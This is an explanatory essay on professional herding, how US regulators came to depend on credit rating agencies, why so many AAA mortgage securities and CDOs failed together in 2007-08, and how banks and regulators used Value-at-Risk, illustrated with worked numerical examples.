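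The evidence on reputation conflicts more sharply. John Graham's 1999 study of investment newsletters found that writers with a strong reputation or low ability were more likely to follow Value Line, a well-known investment advisory service. Those with a strong reputation had more to lose by departing from a respected source. But UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts’ earnings forecasts* describes research by Wei Chen, Lili Dai and Hun-Tong Tan in which more reputable stock analysts relied less on the earnings guidance that companies publish. These studies are the closest parallels here to officials who consult the same AI model, because both concern people who follow a shared source instead of one another.

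Differences between the sources might explain this. Value Line is an independent adviser, so a newsletter that agrees with it may look competent. But clients may expect a good analyst to question a company's guidance about itself. A respected professional's gain from following a source may depend on whether her clients think a competent person would agree with it.

Another flaw in simple comparisons between people with strong and weak reputations is that the first group is probably more able. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, by Liyue Yan, avoids most of this problem by comparing award-winning stock analysts with runners-up. In one annual poll of investors, the last analyst to win a place and the first to miss one are typically little more than a point apart, so the award changes their reputations far more than it reflects any difference in talent. Yan also compares how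 each group's herding changed after the award, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between them. Overall, the results fit the prediction that a better reputation leads to less herding.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of ages, because an award does not change an analyst's age or experience. But it may make the winner more confident in her own information, and Yan's model includes this effect alongside the protection that a good reputation gives. Even an analyst who cared only about accuracy would copy less if she became more confident. Winners may also get better access to company executives, which would reduce their need to copy. The award is therefore clearer evidence that reputation affects herding than that analysts herd to protect their reputations.

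The evidence that professionals herd to protect their careers is strongest in studies that observe the penalty for standing apart as well as the herding itself. Two studies of fund managers, using data from different periods and different measures of conformity, found that inexperienced managers who stood apart were more likely to lose their positions. Both also found that inexperienced managers stood apart less than experienced ones. A desire to learn from others would explain why they conformed more, but not why those who stood apart were more likely to lose their positions. Neither study shows a manager buying something she privately thought was a mistake, and the effects are small enough that many managers may never have done so.

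### Officials whose judgements nobody scores

All these studies concern people in finance or economic forecasting. Chevalier and Ellison chose fund managers partly because anyone can look up their returns, investments and job changes. A planning officer has no comparable record, because if she refuses permission for a house, nobody will learn whether it would have spoiled the street.

The example of Anna and Ben suggests that herding does not diminish when nobody learns the outcome, even though an official whom nobody can prove wrong has no blame to share. Suppose their evaluator sees both decisions but never learns whether the project was good. If the evaluator takes those decisions at face value, Ben's reputation will be 0.60 if he agrees with Anna and 0.33 if he does not. Copying her against his own signal gave him only 0.56 on average when the outcome became known, so he is slightly more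 tempted to copy when it stays unknown.

The difference between known and unknown outcomes is clearer if smart managers' errors are independent. When the outcome was known and the odds were even, Ben gained nothing by copying Anna. When the outcome is unknown, his reputation is 0.54 if he agrees with her and 0.45 if he disagrees, because agreement is then the only evidence that he was right. A supervisor who cannot check an official's answers may likewise judge the official by whether colleagues would have given the same answers.

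This holds only if the supervisor looks at the decisions. In many offices no one reads a file again until somebody complains, appeals or calls a newspaper, so supervisors see failures much more often than successes. An official in that position faces something like the left-hand column of Chevalier and Ellison's table, where unconventional managers fared worst. She doesn't get the better chance of promotion that bold young managers had when they succeeded, which would make her more cautious than a fund manager. But many officials are much harder to dismiss, and Jiang and Verardo found little benefit from herding among managers whose experience had made them more secure. The financial studies therefore suggest a plausible reason for officials to conform, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how many would.

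A public agency could collect the evidence that trading records lack. It could ask officers to write down their own judgement of a case before they see a colleague's. The agency could then choose at random whether the supervisor will learn who made the final decision. Officers who copy to protect themselves should copy less when the supervisor cannot identify them, while those who copy because they think the colleague knows more would have the same reason to copy either way.

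## How did regulators and investors come to rely on the same credit ratings?

Nobody was required to use credit ratings for the first two decades of their existence. John Moody published the first in 1909, in a manual that graded the bonds of American railroad companies. By 1924, Fitch and the two firms that later merged into Standard & Poor's (S&P) were also selling ratings. Companies did not yet have to publish standardised accounts, so small investors had few other ways to learn about a distant borrower. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) treats the sales as evidence that investors found the ratings worth paying for.

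### Judges, then bank examiners

American courts used the manuals before regulators did. Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013), in *Understanding Rating Addiction*, searched court reports from 1900 to 1940 and found that judges cited the manuals much more often from the 1920s. Sometimes a court used them only for facts. A Massachusetts court in 1902 was considering bonds that some trustees had bought, and it used Poor's manual to show that the company issuing them had not been covering its expenses. In a 1922 case, however, the judge relied on the grade itself. A trustee had bought bonds in 1915 at about 98, and they had since fallen to between 70 and 72. The judge assessed the purchase by looking up the bonds in Moody's 1914 manual, which rated them A, and also noted that two highly reputable banking houses had brought them to market.

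Bank regulators followed in 1931, when bond prices were collapsing. A bank that valued its bonds at market prices might have had to report losses large enough to make it insolvent. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised nationally chartered banks, told his examiners not to demand write-downs on government bonds or on any bond in the top four grades. Banks still had to value lower-rated bonds at market prices. If $1 million of rated corporate bonds had fallen to $800,000, a bank had to report the $200,000 loss only if the bonds were rated below the top four grades. Flandreau and Sławatyniec infer that the examiners already knew what a rating was, because the instruction did not explain it.

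In 1936 regulators barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". Two years later, after objections, they dropped the reference to manuals but kept the distinction between speculative and investment-grade bonds, so the agencies' grades remained the standard in practice. White notes that banks held more than a third of all outstanding bonds in 1945. Other investors therefore had a reason to check a bond's grade even if they trusted their own analysis, since the grade determined whether banks could buy it.

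### How the SEC adopted ratings its staff distrusted

The next big step came in 1975, when the SEC revised its "net capital" rule for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. At least fifty broker-dealers had failed between 1968 and 1970, putting their customers' savings at risk, and the SEC wanted one rule for the whole industry. The rule limited a firm's debts to a multiple of its capital. When calculating its capital, a firm had to count some securities at less than full value, a reduction known as a haircut. With a 10 per cent haircut, a bond worth $1 million counts as $900,000.

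Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, reconstructed the decision from the SEC's archives. The draft published in late 1972 did not mention ratings. The idea of using them came from firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, whose own rules had used ratings to set haircuts since 1939. Of the 151 letters the SEC received about the draft, only thirteen mentioned the rating agencies, and nine of those recommended making their ratings compulsory.

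Some of the SEC's staff objected because they preferred to use market prices and had recently seen a rating fail badly. A division of Moody's had graded the debt of the railroad company Penn Central "prime" until three weeks before the company went bankrupt in 1970, although people in that division already knew it was in trouble. Around the same time, the agencies had begun charging bond issuers instead of the investors who read the ratings, which gave them a motive to please the borrowers they were grading. White suggests they made the change because photocopiers had made it too easy to share the manuals, but nobody has established the reason. In September 1973 Lee Pickard, the official most involved in drafting the rule, said his staff were still unsure about ratings because the SEC traditionally did not comment on the merits of a security.

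Two months later the SEC proposed to use them anyway. The final rule required ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a new category that it did not define. The SEC did not reveal until March 1976, in a letter to Lehman Brothers, that it meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch. White thinks the SEC created the category to stop bogus agencies from selling AAA grades to anyone who paid, though he did not consult the archives. Smith and Wright suggest that the SEC chose to use ratings at all because vague rules gave its officials more discretion, and because those officials were under pressure to find a simple method and other bodies were already using ratings without obvious trouble.

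Soon afterwards, Congress and SEC staff examined the agencies' record but not their new status. In June 1976 a congressional committee questioned executives of Moody's and S&P about New York City, whose bonds had kept high ratings until shortly before its financial crisis. Nobody at the hearings mentioned that the SEC had just made the agencies' ratings compulsory for broker-dealers. The following year the SEC's staff reported that both agencies had failed to investigate the city's finances properly, but did not suggest reconsidering the rule.

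Other regulators adopted the SEC's category or wrote similar rules. State insurance regulators tied insurers' capital to the ratings of their bonds, and federal rules made ratings a factor in the decisions of company pension plans. Money market funds invest in short-term debt, and many savers treat them like bank accounts. In the early 1990s the SEC told these funds to rely on recognised agencies when choosing what was safe enough to hold. Each new rule increased the number of institutions that could not easily stop using the agencies' ratings.

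### Less capital for a higher grade

In November 2001, after seven years of proposals, American bank regulators tied the capital requirements for many securitised assets to the assets' credit ratings. They explained in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001) that they wanted a bank's capital to reflect the risk of the particular tranche it held, and that ratings offered a ready-made scale.

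Regulators give each kind of asset a weight, and a bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount. Suppose home loans have a weight of 50 per cent and AAA securities made from them have a weight of 20 per cent. A bank with $100 million of loans needs 8 per cent of $50 million, which is $4 million. If it sells the loans and buys $100 million of the securities, it needs 8 per cent of $20 million, which is $1.6 million. The table assumes that either investment earns $500,000 a year after the cost of borrowing.

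| $100 million invested in | Home loans | AAA securities |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| Yearly profit as a share of capital | 12.5% | 31.25% |
| Loss that would use up the capital | 4% | 1.6% |

The lower requirement makes sense if the rating is right. Suppose the lower tranches absorb the first 10 per cent of losses, and 3 per cent of the money goes unpaid. A bank that owned the loans would lose $3 million, while a bank that owned the AAA securities would lose nothing. But if the rating is wrong, the second bank has less than half as much capital to absorb the losses. It may also have invested more, because $4 million of capital is enough to hold $250 million of AAA securities.

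Every bank under the same rule had the same incentive to make this switch, so their portfolios could become alike through spurious herding, without any bank copying another or worrying about its reputation.

Banks could also reduce their capital requirements by holding securities guaranteed by an AAA-rated insurer, which required relatively little capital. In its statement for 2007, AIG reported selling $379 billion of such protection to give financial institutions "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation" (quoted in Soroushian 2016, *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*).

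Basel II, the Basel Committee's revised standard for bank capital, extended the approach internationally. According to *Whither the credit ratings industry?* (Deb, Manning and colleagues, 2011), it let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of many loans if their supervisors approved. Banks without approval had to use outside ratings, and every bank had to use them for rated securitisations it did not hold for trading. The Committee published the comprehensive version in June 2006, about when American house prices stopped rising, so Basel II can explain little of the earlier buying, except by banks preparing for it.

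### Did the agencies sell information or permission?

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, a law article named after two American film critics, argued that such rules had changed what the agencies were selling. The article compares bond ratings with film reviews and asks how far the law is responsible for the difference between them. Filmgoers can ignore a critic they no longer trust, but a bank that distrusts a rating agency still needs its grades to know which bonds it may buy and how much capital they require. A company that wants to sell bonds to the bank therefore still has to pay for a rating. Partnoy calls the agencies' privilege a "regulatory license". It would explain what Deb and colleagues describe as his paradox, that the agencies grew richer while their ratings seemed to become less informative.

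Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, had made the same complaint in 1995. He said that once governments used ratings as a regulatory tool, issuers were paying for "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government".

The SEC's recognition of DBRS, a Canadian agency, in 2003 offers a test of this idea because it changed the legal effect of DBRS's ratings but not the information in them. Soroushian reports research by Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, who found that securities then rose in value if DBRS had rated them higher than the other recognised agencies had and the higher rating reduced regulatory requirements. A belief that the SEC's decision showed DBRS was good at its job would not explain why the gain depended on the regulatory benefit. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found a similar effect after regulators cut the capital requirement for highly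 rated securities backed by commercial mortgages in 2002. Those securities became more expensive relative to similar corporate bonds, while lower-rated ones did not.

These findings show that investors valued the license, but the evidence is that ratings of ordinary company bonds also contained a good deal of information. The table gives the percentage of companies in each S&P category that defaulted within a year, as reported by Deb and colleagues for 1981 to 2009.

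| Rating | Average year | Worst year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AA | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| BBB | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| BB | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 4.9 | 13.8 |
| CCC or lower | 28.0 | 48.4 |

The agencies made some serious mistakes. The energy company Enron kept its investment grade until a few days before it went bankrupt in late 2001, just as American regulators were writing ratings into the bank capital rule. But on average the ranking was right, and investors could check it easily. S&P rated 1,386 companies in 1981 and 5,860 in 2009, and defaults are public, so anyone could see whether companies with lower grades had defaulted more often. An investor who doubted a company's grade could compare it with the company's accounts and the price of its bonds. Mortgage securities had a much shorter record and were harder to analyse, which is partly why their ratings failed.

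Ratings also saved investors from duplicating work. Suppose 200 funds each hold $500,000 of a company's bonds, and a proper study of the company costs $20,000. Each fund would spend 4 per cent of its holding on the study, and together they would spend $4 million to learn the same thing. An agency could do the study once. The historian Richard Sylla, whose work Smith and Wright summarise, thinks critics overlook the value of the agencies' analysis and regards the SEC's recognition of particular agencies as a minor detail.

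The description "minor" is hard to reconcile with the price changes after DBRS's recognition. But Partnoy's thesis does not explain why investors bought ratings before 1931 or why judges consulted them. Flandreau and Sławatyniec argue that the courts had already given the agencies a "legal license", which created similar conflicts of interest. Most likely, regulators adopted a source people already trusted and then made it hard to stop using. By 2011, Deb and colleagues thought market participants could not have ignored ratings even if they considered them unreliable.

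### How a rating could defend a purchase

These rules restricted purchases of low-rated bonds and made highly rated ones cheaper to hold, but none of them required anyone to buy a highly rated bond. A manager's agreement with her clients also helps explain why she might buy an AAA security she distrusted.

An investment mandate is the set of instructions a client gives to whoever manages its money. A pension fund's trustees can't follow every decision the manager makes, and she may want to take more risk than they would like. So they may allow her to buy only investment-grade bonds, or judge her results against an index of such bonds. Deb and colleagues point out that the trustees then delegate part of their supervision to the rating agency. Life insurers and mutual funds had similar mandates.

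A mandate of this kind makes it easier for a manager to defend a purchase that goes wrong. Anyone can look up whether the bond had the required grade when she bought it, and if it did, she followed the trustees' instructions. Without the mandate, the trustees would have to ask whether the purchase was prudent, and experts might disagree about that.

She has no such defence for staying out. Suppose one AAA security pays 5 per cent and another pays 5.5. She suspects that the second is riskier than its rating implies, so she invests her $200 million fund in the first and earns $1 million a year less than a rival who put the same amount in the second. Because both securities are rated AAA, the two managers appear to have taken the same risk, and she looks less able. It may be years before events prove her right. Deb and colleagues report the economist Charles Calomiris's argument that fund managers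 therefore had their own reasons to welcome generous ratings, which let them buy a wider range of securities and made their returns look better for the risk they seemed to be taking.

This defence worked with clients but would not necessarily have worked as well in court. White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* quotes the standard warning on S&P's ratings that users "should not rely on any credit rating or other opinion contained herein" when they invest. In *Quinn v. McGraw-Hill* (1999), a court found that an investor's reliance on a rating had been unreasonable. But that investor was suing S&P's parent company, whereas a manager usually has to satisfy only clients who chose the rating as their test. The 1922 trustee case is closer to the manager's position, and the judge in that case treated the rating as evidence of prudence, alongside the reputation of the banking houses.

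### Why three agencies?

Moody's and S&P dominated the ratings business before the SEC gave them any special status. Around 1970, according to figures cited by Smith and Wright, both agencies rated 60 per cent of bonds by value, Moody's alone rated another 35 per cent, and S&P alone rated the remaining 5 per cent. Large agencies have an advantage. An agency that knows one airline's finances can rate the next airline more cheaply, and a borrower gains little from a good rating if investors have never heard of the agency that gave it.

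The SEC's rule then made it hard for newcomers to catch up. Banks and insurers had little reason to read an unrecognised agency's ratings, which did not count under their rules, so borrowers had little reason to pay for them. The SEC never published its criteria for recognition or explained its decisions. It recognised only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000. It added DBRS in 2003 and another agency in 2005, after Congress had asked why there were so few. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still earned more than 90 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2005.

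Requiring two ratings, as the net capital rule did, may have been meant to guard against one agency rating too generously, but it also reduced competition. If every bond needs ratings from two of three equally popular agencies, each agency rates two-thirds of all bonds, and a borrower unhappy with one of its two agencies can only switch to the third.

Competition also works poorly when customers cannot tell a bad agency from an unlucky one. Deb and colleagues suggest that a poor performer is then more likely to keep its position. Customers find it even harder to tell the difference if all three agencies make the same mistake, for the same reason that Ben's reputation suffered little when Anna was wrong too.

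## Why did so many top-rated securities fail at once?

In 2007 fewer than 1 per cent of corporate bonds had a AAA rating, compared with about 60 per cent of structured products such as mortgage-backed securities and CDOs. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how banks could make so many AAA securities out of risky debts, and why a small mistake in assessing those debts could leave the securities much riskier than their ratings implied.

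### How risky loans became AAA securities

Their simplest example has two loans, each of which pays back either $1 or nothing and has a 10 per cent chance of default. A bank pools the loans and sells two tranches, each promising $1. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either loan defaults, while the senior tranche loses only if both do.

If the two loans default independently, the chance that both default is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, so the senior tranche is ten times safer than either loan. If they always default together, the senior tranche fails 10 per cent of the time and pooling has not reduced the risk. The correlation between the defaults is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In between, the chance that both default is 1 per cent plus the correlation times 9 percentage points.

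The last column of the table shows which bonds have had a similar default rate over ten years, according to Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues reproduce.

| Correlation | Chance that the senior tranche fails | Grade with a similar default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | AA |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | BBB |
| 1 | 10% | BB-plus, just below investment grade |

The loans are equally risky in every row. An analyst who wrongly assumes that their defaults are independent will give an AA rating to a tranche that deserves a BBB, even if she estimates each borrower's risk correctly.

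If the bank instead pools three loans and sells three tranches, the safest tranche fails only if all three loans default. When defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 per cent, lower than Fitch's ten-year figure of 0.19 per cent for AAA bonds. The middle tranche has a 2.8 per cent chance of failing, so two-thirds of the money is now in tranches that look safer than the loans.

The agencies had built their reputations on rating company bonds, where the correlation between defaults hardly mattered. An analyst can rate an airline's bonds without knowing whether a supermarket is likely to fail in the same year, but to rate a tranche she needs to know how likely the underlying debts are to default together.

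### How CDOs magnified mistakes

The junior tranche in the two-loan example has a 19 per cent chance of failing if defaults are independent. Tranches like this could be hard to sell, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating a new source of demand for junior tranches. A bank can pool two junior tranches from separate pairs of loans and create a new senior tranche that loses money only if both fail. If all the defaults are independent, the new tranche has a 3.6 per cent chance of failing, so it looks much safer than the original loans even though it is built from claims that were riskier than those loans.

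A second round of pooling also magnifies any mistake about correlation. Suppose a CDO pools two of the senior tranches, and one of its own tranches loses money only if both fail. If each senior tranche has a 1 per cent chance of failing and they are independent, the CDO tranche has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing. But if the correlation between the two loans behind each senior tranche is 0.3, and the pairs are still independent of each other, each senior tranche is 3.7 times as risky as the analyst thought and the CDO tranche is almost 14 times as risky. If all four loans always default together, the CDO tranche is a thousand times as risky.

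Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic case, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6 and 12 per cent, qualified for the lowest investment grade. They then put the 40 middle tranches into a CDO and divided it in the same way. The CDO's own middle tranche qualified for AAA. The table shows the ratings, without plus and minus signs, that these tranches would have deserved if the original assumptions had been wrong.

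| Assumption | Middle tranche of a pool | Middle tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | BBB | AAA |
| Correlation of 0.4 | BB | B |
| Correlation of 0.6 | B | C |
| 7.5% chance of default | B | BBB |
| 10% chance of default | CCC | Too risky for any grade |

The top tranches of the original pools held up far better. When each bond's chance of default doubled to 10 per cent, these tranches' expected payments fell by only 0.01 per cent, though their rating still dropped from AAA into the A range. Default rates differ so little between the highest grades that a tranche can lose its AAA rating and still be very likely to pay in full.

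### How many top ratings failed

Moody's gave its AAA rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and 83 per cent of them were later downgraded, according to a statement at a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing included in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The securities numbered 9,029, more than 30 for every working day.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, used Moody's records to count downgrades of structured securities of every kind. Moody's downgraded 885 tranches in 2006, 6,801 in 2007 and 29,545 in the first nine months of 2008. Nearly a third of the tranches it downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had been AAA. An earlier version of the paper (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, or steps on the rating scale. Ten notches is enough to take a AAA security below investment grade.

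CDOs made from mortgage securities and other consumer debts did especially badly. Coval and colleagues report that Moody's downgraded 14 per cent of the AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007 alone. Of 30 tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had gone from AAA to junk by the following summer. By the time Benmelech and Dlugosz wrote, CDOs of this kind accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion that financial institutions worldwide had written off.

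The year the lenders made the loans also mattered. White says the agencies had been most optimistic about securities based on mortgages from 2005 and 2006, the last years of the boom. Market prices for insuring subprime bonds varied in the same way. According to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023), in July 2008 these prices implied losses of between 11 and 56 per cent on the lowest-priority AAA bonds, depending on when banks had issued them.

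Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs that two bond insurers had guaranteed. On average, 70 per cent of the underlying securities were backed by home loans and another 19 per cent were tranches of other housing CDOs. About three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. Real CDOs contained pools that depended on the same housing market, whereas Coval and colleagues had assumed in their simulation that the 40 pools were independent.

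### Did the agencies inflate ratings to win business?

The banks that issued these securities chose and paid the rating agencies, so an agency that was too strict could lose work. White notes that Moody's, for example, lost market share in securities backed by commercial property after it tightened its standards in 2007.

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the early 1970s without a disaster on this scale. White thinks concern for their reputations had kept the agencies honest, because they rated thousands of borrowers and could risk offending any one of them. But mortgage securities came from a small number of banks, each of which could threaten to take a lot of business elsewhere. These securities were also more profitable to rate than company bonds and harder for outsiders to check. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion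 in 2007, mostly because of complex products, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

Some of the agencies' staff knew something was wrong. Coval and colleagues quote an analyst who wrote in an April 2007 email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS* describes other emails in which employees doubted that their ratings would "hold", while their agencies delayed tougher criteria. Soroushian cites research by Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery, who found that rating standards for mortgage securities declined between early 2005 and mid-2007. An agency that had made an honest mistake at the start would have had less reason to become more lenient as the boom went on.

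Ratings can be too generous even if every agency is honest. Suppose a tranche has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and three agencies estimate it at 1, 2 and 3 per cent. The average estimate is correct, but if the issuer hires only the most favourable agency, a practice known as rating shopping, investors see an estimate of 1 per cent. For a simpler security, the estimates might be 1.9, 2 and 2.1 per cent, and shopping would make little difference. White cites a model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp in which rating shopping biases the ratings of complex securities for the same reason.

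If issuers were approaching several agencies and publishing only the best rating, tranches with a single rating should have done worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for this practice, known as rating shopping, and found that such tranches were more likely to be downgraded, especially if the rating came from S&P. But more than 80 per cent of tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for shopping. Rating shopping probably made some ratings less reliable, but it cannot account for most of the failures unless competition for business had already made all three agencies too lenient.

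### Did the agencies have the wrong data?

In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), Weill, who had run Moody's monitoring of American mortgage securities, told the Commission that in early 2007 the company believed the securities it had rated were sufficiently protected. A company under investigation has an obvious reason to say this, but the available data could have misled an honest analyst. Subprime lending had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, and analysts had little evidence of how so many risky borrowers would behave if house prices fell.

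A small example shows how serious that gap could be. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that house prices will fall. If they do, each of two loans has a 55 per cent chance of default, and if they don't, each has a 5 per cent chance. In either case, one borrower's default does not make the other's more likely.

An analyst with data only from years of rising prices would see a 5 per cent default rate and no correlation between defaults. She would estimate the senior tranche's chance of failing at 0.25 per cent. The true chance is 3.25 per cent, and it is 30 per cent if prices fall. Her data are accurate, but her estimate is too low because they include no years of falling prices.

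More than nine-tenths of the senior tranche's risk in this example comes from a fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to insurance against an economic catastrophe, because pooling removes most of the risk of individual borrowers' bad luck but leaves the risk of a general slump. A rating does not show whether a security is likely to fail at the same time as everything else. A tranche and a company bond could therefore both be rated AAA even if the tranche was much more likely to fail in a crisis.

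Bad data and bad incentives could both have contributed. An agency that earned large fees from mortgage securities had little reason to look for evidence that would have made it rate fewer of them AAA. But some mistakes are hard to explain by greed alone. In May 2008, for example, Moody's admitted that a programming error had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

### Ratings that stayed high after the business had gone

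Douglas Lucas, a former analyst at Moody's and the Swiss bank UBS, argues that the agencies were simply bad at their work. His evidence comes from a period when the agencies had little new business to win. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 and $203 billion in the first half of 2007, but only $27 billion in the second half and almost none in 2008 and 2009. New subprime CDOs disappeared even more suddenly. If fees had been the main reason for generous ratings, S&P should then have been free to correct them, and its badly damaged reputation gave it a reason to do so.

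S&P was slow to downgrade subprime bonds. In April 2008 UBS analysts predicted that 292 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July the analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and S&P rated 39 of those investment grade. All 257 eventually lost everything. In February 2009 S&P was still forecasting smaller losses on subprime mortgages than analysts at four large banks had forecast two or three months earlier.

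This is good evidence that removing the fees would not have been enough to make ratings accurate. It is weaker evidence about skill, because S&P could have had other reasons to delay. White points out that the agencies have long been deliberately slow to change ratings, to avoid reacting to every temporary setback, and that they did this before issuers paid them. People may also be reluctant to admit that their earlier judgements were badly wrong. Neither reason easily explains a AAA rating on a bond that was about to lose principal after house prices had fallen by 15 per cent. But Lucas is comparing S&P with analysts at UBS, his former employer, and those analysts did not keep the bank from losing tens of billions of dollars on subprime investments.

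He doesn't think incentives were irrelevant either. In his view, S&P lost its skill because for decades it didn't need skill to make money, since issuers wanted high ratings and regulators made investors use them. This would explain why the ratings did not improve as soon as the fees dried up. It also means the dispute between incentives and competence is partly about timing. Fees may explain why the agencies lowered their standards during the boom, while the loss of skill may explain why they were so slow to correct the resulting ratings.

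### One forecast of house prices

The ratings all relied on house prices continuing to rise, so the securities could fail together. Greed or carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because analysts could have made different mistakes about different securities, in which case some would have failed while others did well.

Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a conference call with Fitch in March 2007. According to the investor, Fitch said its model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year. It said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for an extended period. In that case, the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

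A fall in house prices undermined every part of the calculation. More borrowers defaulted, and each default cost investors more because the house was worth less. The same fall affected many borrowers at once, so defaults were also more closely correlated than the agencies had expected. Lucas reports that in February 2007 JPMorgan analysts looked at 40 subprime bonds with the lowest investment-grade rating. They expected 20 to default if house prices stayed flat that year, and 36 if prices fell by just 3 per cent.

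By September 2007 the latest figures showed that house prices in 20 large American cities had fallen 6.2 per cent in a year. The fall was 9.7 per cent in Detroit, 8.8 per cent in Tampa and 7.8 per cent in San Diego. These cities are far apart and have different economies, so an investor who had spread her money among them would have expected some protection.

Asking another agency would not have given her much protection either. All three used versions of the same standard method for estimating how often the debts in a CDO would default together. Coval and colleagues think the agencies' ratings in general assumed that the good years would continue. Benmelech and Dlugosz add that banks designed their CDOs to fit the agencies' models, and that the CDOs were so alike that any mistake in a model was repeated in many of them.

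When the agencies misjudged Enron in 2001, the mistake did little harm to an investor who owned the bonds of ten different companies. An investor who owned AAA tranches of ten different mortgage CDOs in 2007 was less diversified than she might have thought, because all ten ratings depended on the same forecast of house prices. The ratings on other investors' similar securities depended on it too, so when prices fell, the forecast was wrong for all of them.

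## What happened when banks and regulators relied on Value-at-Risk?

A bank's VaR depends on how much the value of its portfolio changes from day to day. If daily returns average about zero and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the formula is:

VaR = z × σ × V × √h

Here V is the value of the portfolio, σ is its volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) and h is the number of trading days. The value of z depends on how rare a loss the bank wants to measure. For a 99 per cent VaR it is 2.33, because a normally distributed return falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1 per cent of the time.

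A $100 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1 per cent therefore has a one-day VaR of 2.33 × 1 per cent × $100 million, or about $2.3 million. Its ten-day VaR is only √10 times as large, or about $7.4 million, because good and bad days partly cancel out. The √10 shortcut fails if volatility changes during the ten days or if one bad day makes another more likely.

Many banks avoid assuming a bell curve by using historical simulation. A bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 500 trading days. The 99 per cent VaR is roughly the fifth-worst result. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large American banks, three of which used the standard form of this method. The banks' price histories went back between one and five years, so a bank's data could easily include no serious slump.

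### What the number leaves out

VaR does not measure how bad the worst 1 per cent of outcomes could be, so a bank can hide a large risk among them. If it sells insurance against an event that has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening tomorrow, it collects the premium and its VaR need not rise, however large the payout would be.

A bank also cannot safely add up the VaRs of its departments. Suppose two departments each hold a loan that has a 0.9 per cent chance of defaulting and would then cost the bank $10 million. Each loan has a 99 per cent VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 per cent. But if the defaults are independent, the chance of at least one default is 1.8 per cent, so the two loans together have a 99 per cent VaR of $10 million.

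Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, thought 99 per cent was the wrong confidence level for regulators to choose. A bank should expect its daily loss to exceed its 99 per cent Value-at-Risk two or three times a year, whereas capital rules are supposed to protect the financial system from events that happen perhaps once in a generation.

### How banks came to set their own capital requirements

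Banks began using VaR in the early 1990s to monitor their traders. In 1996 the Basel Committee amended its capital rules to let banks, with their supervisors' approval, use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed for their trading books, the assets they held to trade. There was a good case for this, because a bank's model can account for thousands of positions that partly offset one another, which a fixed table of risk weights cannot.

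The Committee allowed for error in the banks' figures. A bank's capital requirement was at least three times its average ten-day 99 per cent VaR over the past 60 trading days, or its latest VaR if that was higher. The bank also had to backtest its VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. The table shows how exceptions affected the capital requirement for the $100 million portfolio, leaving out an extra charge for risks particular to one issuer.

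| Exceptions in the past 250 trading days | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | $22 million |
| 5 | 3.40 | $25 million |
| 7 | 3.65 | $27 million |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $29 million |

An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 days. It has about an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more through bad luck, so the penalty starts small. A bank with ten exceptions has almost certainly underestimated its risk.

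These safeguards added little capital for assets whose prices had hardly moved. If $100 million of AAA securities had a daily volatility of 0.02 per cent, the same calculation would require only $0.4 million of capital, because the multiplier would triple a VaR that was already close to zero.

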